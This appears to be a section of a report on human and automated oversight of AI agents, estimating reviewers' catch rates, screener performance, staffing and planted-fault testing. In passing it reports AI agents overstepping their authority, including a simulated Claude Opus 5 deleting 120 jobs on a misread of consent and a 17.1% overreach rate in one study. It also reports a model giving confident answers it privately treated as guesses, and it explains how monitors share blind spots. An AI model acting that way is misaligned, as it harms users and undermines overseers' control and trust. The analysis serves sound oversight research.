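Even if a tired person adds only 0.6 percentage points, one reason to keep human reviewers is that tests measure a screener only against faults somebody has thought of. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one. When the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. People can notice something odd without having a rule for it, although a reviewer who is skimming probably won't.

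The screener and the agent may also make the same mistake. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 had been reminded that deleting data needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current message. It reasoned that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" already counted, and deleted 120 jobs. Many of the classifier's misses come from the same misreading of consent, and since both are Claude models, they may well share the tendency. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier prevents the agent from passing on its justification, but the classifier can still arrive at the same one independently. Human review only partly solves this, because the testers also tended to miss what the classifier missed.

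A company also needs someone to answer for what its agent does. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Kunsman checks every call when he works on live infrastructure, and that responsibility is a good reason to do so. It is a weaker reason to have someone approve hundreds of routine commands, because a reviewer who can't realistically catch the faults takes the blame for them without making them less likely.

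Anthropic has some evidence from real use that routine manual approval protects users poorly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not a random sample, and an AI model graded the harm. Users may also have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is. The comparison therefore can't show that manual approval caused more harm, but it also provides no evidence that manual approval prevented any.

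All three reasons for keeping people apply more strongly to a few decisions than to a continuous stream. Plans are one example, since users reject them far more often than they reject permission prompts. Reviewing a plan is also a good time to settle what the user consents to. If the user and the agent agree in advance on which branches to delete, neither the agent nor the screener has to guess what "clean up" covers.

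High-stakes actions also call for human review, as Anthropic advises, and some engineers add anything that reaches their colleagues. Vorwerck reports that Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. The letting agency could likewise hold every payment and every message containing bank details, whatever the screener's verdict.

People can also audit, without a deadline, a sample of what the screener released. Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 5's training used AI tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes. Claude models then read roughly 400 in full, and a person examined the notable claims directly. The review found that the model sometimes gave users confident answers that it had treated as guesses in its reasoning.

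A small audit is unlikely to find an error that occurs once in 90,000 messages, but is good at finding a new kind of error that the agent makes regularly. If one message in a hundred gave tenants the wrong notice period, a random sample of 300 messages would have a 95% chance of including at least one such error. Reading the sample would take two and a half hours, and the agency could then add a screener rule to check every later message for the same error.

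## Estimated catch rates for three AI streams

Estimating what share of an agent's faults reviewers would stop requires assumptions, because published measurements provide only some of the numbers.

### Multiplying the four steps

As before, the catch rate is a product in which each share counts only the faults for which the previous step succeeded:

C = share reviewed in time × share noticed × share judged correctly × share stopped at the right point

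Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured most of such a chain. They gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, an error that passed the automatic checks. Of the 71 silent defects, participants produced evidence that exposed 35, for instance by running a test that gave a wrong answer. They recognised what the evidence meant for 30 of those, and fixed 26 of the 30. The product is

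35/71 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 26/71, or 37%

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 39%. The largest loss came at the beginning, even though people did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those 65, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example.

The multiplication is exact when all the shares come from one chain like this. It can be wrong when they come from separate studies, because some faults are hard at every step. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard. A reviewer notices 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and would judge the same percentages correctly if shown them all. Both averages are 60%, which suggests a catch rate of 36%. The true rate is 81% for easy faults and 9% for hard ones, or 45% overall. Multiplying the averages gives too low a rate here because the reviewer has already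 missed most of the faults that would have been hard to judge.

With two reviewers who can each stop an item, the error goes the other way. If each of them misses 10% of the easy faults and 70% of the hard ones, the averages suggest that both will miss 16%. In fact both will miss 25%, because they mostly miss the same ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the correction as a covariance, following earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on software failures:

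P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, which vary from fault to fault. The product uses their averages, and the covariance measures how much they rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 0.09, the difference between 36% and 45%.

In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the covariance between the testers' and the classifier's misses was only 0.9 percentage points. It could easily be larger elsewhere, especially where a few kinds of fault are hard for everyone to catch.

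### Three streams and their inputs

The first stream is an AI host on live audio, with one reviewer, a dump button and a ten-second delay. The second is a coding agent whose commands each wait 30 seconds and then run unless the reviewer stops them. The third is a fleet of 1,000 agents, each taking one action a minute, with a screener that sends 1% of the actions to people and releases the rest.

In the table, M marks a share measured on people or screeners checking agents' actions. C marks a share taken from another setting, such as baggage screening, and A marks an assumption.

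| Stream and estimate | Reviewed in time | Noticed | Judged correctly | Stopped at the right point | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live audio, low | 90% A | 50% A | 70% A | 85% A | 27% |
| Live audio, middle | 97% A | 70% C | 90% A | 97% A | 59% |
| Live audio, high | 99% A | 93% C | 98% A | 99% A | 89% |
| Coding agent, low | 57% C | 13.6% M, including judging | – | 79% A | 6% |
| Coding agent, middle | 90% A | 49% C | 86% C | 92% A | 35% |
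| Coding agent, high | 98% A | 75% C, including judging | – | 99% A | 73% |
| Fleet, low | 30% M | 50% A | 70% A | 95% A | 10% |
| Fleet, middle | 83% M | 70% C | 90% A | 98% A | 51% |
| Fleet, high | 93% M | 93% C | 95% A | 99% A | 81% |

The low estimate uses the worst value for every input, and the high estimate uses the best. Such combinations would be unusual in practice, but they could occur, since a tired reviewer may notice less, judge worse and press later.

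For the first two streams, the last share depends on how often the reviewer acts before the delay ends. Response times usually include a few very slow ones, so the estimates use a skewed distribution:

share in time = Φ(ln(d / m) / 0.5)

Here d is the delay, m is the reviewer's median time to complete a stop, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The 0.5 is an assumed value that sets the spread. If live audio has a ten-second delay and the reviewer's median time is four seconds, ln(10 / 4) / 0.5 is 1.83, and the reviewer stops 97% of faults in time.

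### The host on live audio

The reviewer has only one stream to hear, so almost every fault reaches them unless they are away from the desk or talking to somebody. In the middle estimate, noticing the fault is the step most likely to fail. The 70% rate for this step comes from the simulated baggage search, in which people missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images. That rate may be too high for speech, which the reviewer hears only once, and for faults much rarer than 1%. The high estimate uses 93%, the share of targets people found when half the images contained one.

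The figures for correct judgments assume a rule about particular words or about accusations against named people. Under a rule such as "no false statements", reviewers would judge a far smaller share correctly in ten seconds, which would lower the estimated catch rate. The broadcast cases can't be used to check any of these figures, because investigators saw them only after something had gone wrong.

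The estimate also assumes that the delay is at its full length whenever a fault arrives. The owner can ensure this by pausing the host after each dump until the delay has built back up.

### The coding agent with a 30-second hold

If each step takes five seconds and then waits 30 seconds, the reviewer sees a command every 35 seconds. That is enough time to read most of them, so the catch rate depends mainly on whether the reviewer does. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of 203 developers reported that they watched their agent's output and stepped in when needed. The low estimate uses this figure as the share of commands reviewed in time, which is a rough substitution because it is a share of developers. In the same survey, 61% of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

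The low estimate for noticing and judging uses the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The middle estimate uses the chain that Dissanayake and colleagues measured, and the high estimate uses the 75% of defects that participants resolved on their easiest task. They resolved 8% on the hardest task, so the type of fault may matter more than any feature of the review arrangement.

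Dissanayake and colleagues also let people take as long as they liked. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Reading one command is much quicker than checking a whole function, but checking a command that needs a test will take longer than a 30-second hold, so even the middle estimate is too high for those commands.

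Some harmful commands also look harmless however long the reviewer studies them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an agent that runs a script called check-deps.py, which came with the project. The script reads a file of secrets and tries to send it out, but neither the command nor the user's request reveals this. Without any approval system, 19.7% of the test tasks ended in harm. Five automated systems that decided from text alone lowered this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, so the best one prevented about a quarter of the harm.

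When the approver CAPER received a report of each command's effects, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in only 1.0% of safe versions. Without that report, it blocked the command in 61.8% of safe versions. CAPER is a program, but a human reviewer who sees only the command's text lacks the same information. Showing reviewers what a command would change is therefore likely to raise the share of harmful commands they notice more than giving them another 30 seconds would.

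### A thousand agents

The fleet produces 1,000 actions a minute. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing all of them would need

1,000 × 0.5 = 500 people working without pause, or 500 / 0.8 = 625 at 80% utilisation

If each person reviews for 34.6 hours a week, the owner needs about 3,000 employees to fill 625 seats around the clock, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

If a screener sends 1% of actions to people, ten actions arrive for review each minute. Reviewing them fully occupies five people, so at 80% utilisation the owner needs 6.25 reviewers, which means seven on duty and about 34 on the payroll. The closest measured equivalent to that 1% is the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic classified as irreversible. If the screener sent people all irreversible actions and nothing else, the owner would need five reviewers on duty.

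Under the queueing model from the staffing calculation, seven people are enough to keep the share of items released unseen below one in 10,000, if the delay is two minutes and opening an item stops its clock. The share of faults reviewed in time therefore depends almost entirely on which ones the screener flags. The middle estimate uses 83%, the share of real overeager actions that Anthropic's classifier caught. The low estimate uses the roughly 30% that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests, and the high estimate uses 93%, the share of synthetic attacks that the strengthened classifier caught.

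Even the low estimate assumes that the screener flags only 1% of actions, but the classifier flagged about 32% of the ambiguous requests that were safe. At that rate, the fleet would send around 320 items a minute to human review, and seven reviewers could open only 14 of them.

In the middle estimate, the screener flags 83% of faults, but the final catch rate is only 51% because the reviewers mistakenly release nearly two in five of the flagged faults. If the owner let every block stand, the catch rate would be 83%, but the fleet would lose about 14,300 acceptable actions a day. The reviewers' main contribution is letting those actions through.

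### Faults released per day

Suppose one item in 10,000 is a fault. At 150 words a minute and 20 words a sentence, the host speaks 10,800 sentences a day, of which about 1.1 are faults. The coding agent issues about 2,470 commands a day, so it produces about one fault every four days. The fleet takes 1.44 million actions a day, of which 144 are faults.

| Stream | Faults per day | Released, low catch rate | Released, middle | Released, high |
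|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live audio | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fleet | 144 | 130 | 70 | 27 |

In the middle estimates, the host's audience hears roughly three faults a week, and the coding agent runs roughly one bad command a week. The fleet releases 70 faults every day. Its catch rate is higher than the coding agent's, but the number of released faults determines how much damage the owner has to repair.

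The fault rate is the least certain input in these figures. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had consented to. The agent exceeded its authority in 17.1% of scenarios without that statement and in none with it. If we treat each scenario as a 200-step task with one fault in every task that went wrong, 17.1% is about one faulty command in 1,170. At that rate, the fleet would produce over 1,200 faults a day and, with the same catch rate, release about 600. Stating consent clearly may therefore reduce the number of released faults more than any change to the review queue.

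### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle estimates and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Live audio (59%) | Coding agent (35%) | Fleet (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay halved / doubled | 41% / 61% | 19% / 38% | 51% / 51% |
| Attention at its low / high value | 42% / 79% | 11% / 62% | 37% / 68% |
| About half the reviewers / two separate reviewers per item | 30% / 83% | 17% / 58% | 41% / 71% |
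| Screening | 93% with a screener added | 89% with a screener added | 18% / 57% with a weaker / stronger screener |

Attention here means the share of faults noticed. For the coding agent, it also includes judging. The added screeners block 83% of faults on their own.

Delay length matters least, provided the delay is already longer than most responses. Halving the host's delay to five seconds would lower the catch rate by 18 percentage points, because many dumps would come too late, but doubling it to 20 would raise the rate by only two. The fleet's reviewers already open nearly everything within two minutes, so they gain nothing from a longer delay. A longer delay could still help in ways not included in the formula, such as giving the reviewer time to ask the user a question.

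Screening makes the biggest difference for the coding agent and the fleet. The 93% and 89% figures are upper limits because they assume the reviewer and the screener miss different faults. Anthropic's testers added only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate, so the real figures are probably closer to 83%.

More review staff would improve the catch rate most for a live host, at least in theory. The rate falls to 30% if a reviewer listens to only half the airtime, and could reach 83% with two people listening separately. The second figure would again be lower if both listeners tend to miss the same problems.

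Cutting the time per item is another way to reduce staff, but it would probably make reviewers more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. If the fleet's reviewers had 15 seconds per action instead of 30, four of them could handle the queue, but the estimated shares noticed (70%) and judged correctly (90%) would no longer hold.

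The fleet's owner can also spend money on a more suspicious screener or on a second reader. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier caught about 93% of overeager actions but flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Sending everything it flags to people would need 54 reviewers on duty and would raise the catch rate from 51% to 58%. Keeping the current, more selective screener and having two people separately review each flagged action would need 13 reviewers and could raise the catch rate to 71%. Even if the two reviewers missed enough of the same actions to halve that gain, adding a second reader would still improve the catch rate more than the more suspicious screener would, at a much lower cost.

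More flags can also wear reviewers out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 hand-labelled agent actions and a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set limit of reviews, then gets steadily worse. With a limit of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the screener passed every action to the reviewer, and 42% got through when it passed only 64% of them. With a limit of 50, the best screener setting let 22% through. In this simulation, raising the reviewer's limit helped somewhat more than improving the screener's threshold. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue and chose hard actions, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

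The size of each effect depends on how much its input changes. The range for attention is wide partly because nobody has measured attention in full-time reviewers of agents.

### What to measure first

Testing reviewers with planted faults would narrow the ranges most. If the host's owner knew that the reviewer noticed 70% of faults, the estimate for live audio would narrow from 27–89% to 37–67%, a range of 30 percentage points. The range would be 48 points if the owner instead knew the share judged correctly, and 57 if they knew the response times. For the coding agent, measuring noticing and judging together would narrow the estimate from 6–73% to 19–41% if the result matched the middle estimate.

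The fleet's owner should insert the planted faults before the screening step, so that each one tests both the screener and the reviewers. If the performance of both were known, and again fell at the middle values, the range for the estimated catch rate would shrink from 10–81% to 39–55%. The system should also record whether the screener flags each planted fault, whether someone opens it, and whether that person stops it. The owner could not tell from a single overall catch rate whether to improve the screener or give the reviewers more time.

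Planting 100 faults a day in the fleet's output would add less than 1% to what its reviewers read. The measured catch rate would usually be within ten percentage points of the true one after a day, and within two after a month. Measuring the smaller streams would take longer. At one planted fault every two hours, the live host's owner would need just over a week to collect 100. Software could play the planted sentence only in the reviewer's headphones while the audience heard the original. For the coding agent, it could change only the displayed command, as Anthropic did.

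*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends this kind of test and suggests a comparison. Reviewers with enough time and resources first establish the right answers for past cases, and the organisation then checks how many of the same problems people catch under their normal workload. The difference measures how much the workload lowers the catch rate.

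To measure overlap with a screener, reviewers should record their own decision before they see the screener's, as Ghanem proposes for approvals in general. Otherwise they may copy the screener's mistakes, and the two checks will seem to agree without being independent.

Planted faults need to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some X-ray images with planted threats look unrealistic because of visible flaws or implausible situations. A planted command in an unfamiliar style could likewise look unrealistic and inflate the catch rate. Adapting old faults from the agent's own log would help, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept or checked a log of their agents' actions.

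The owner should also space planted faults irregularly and far apart. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the contrast may be exaggerated, but a reviewer who has just found a planted fault is probably more alert for the next few items.

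Asking reviewers how well they are doing wouldn't work, though it would be easier. In the same experiment, participants missed a defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident as when they had found the defect.
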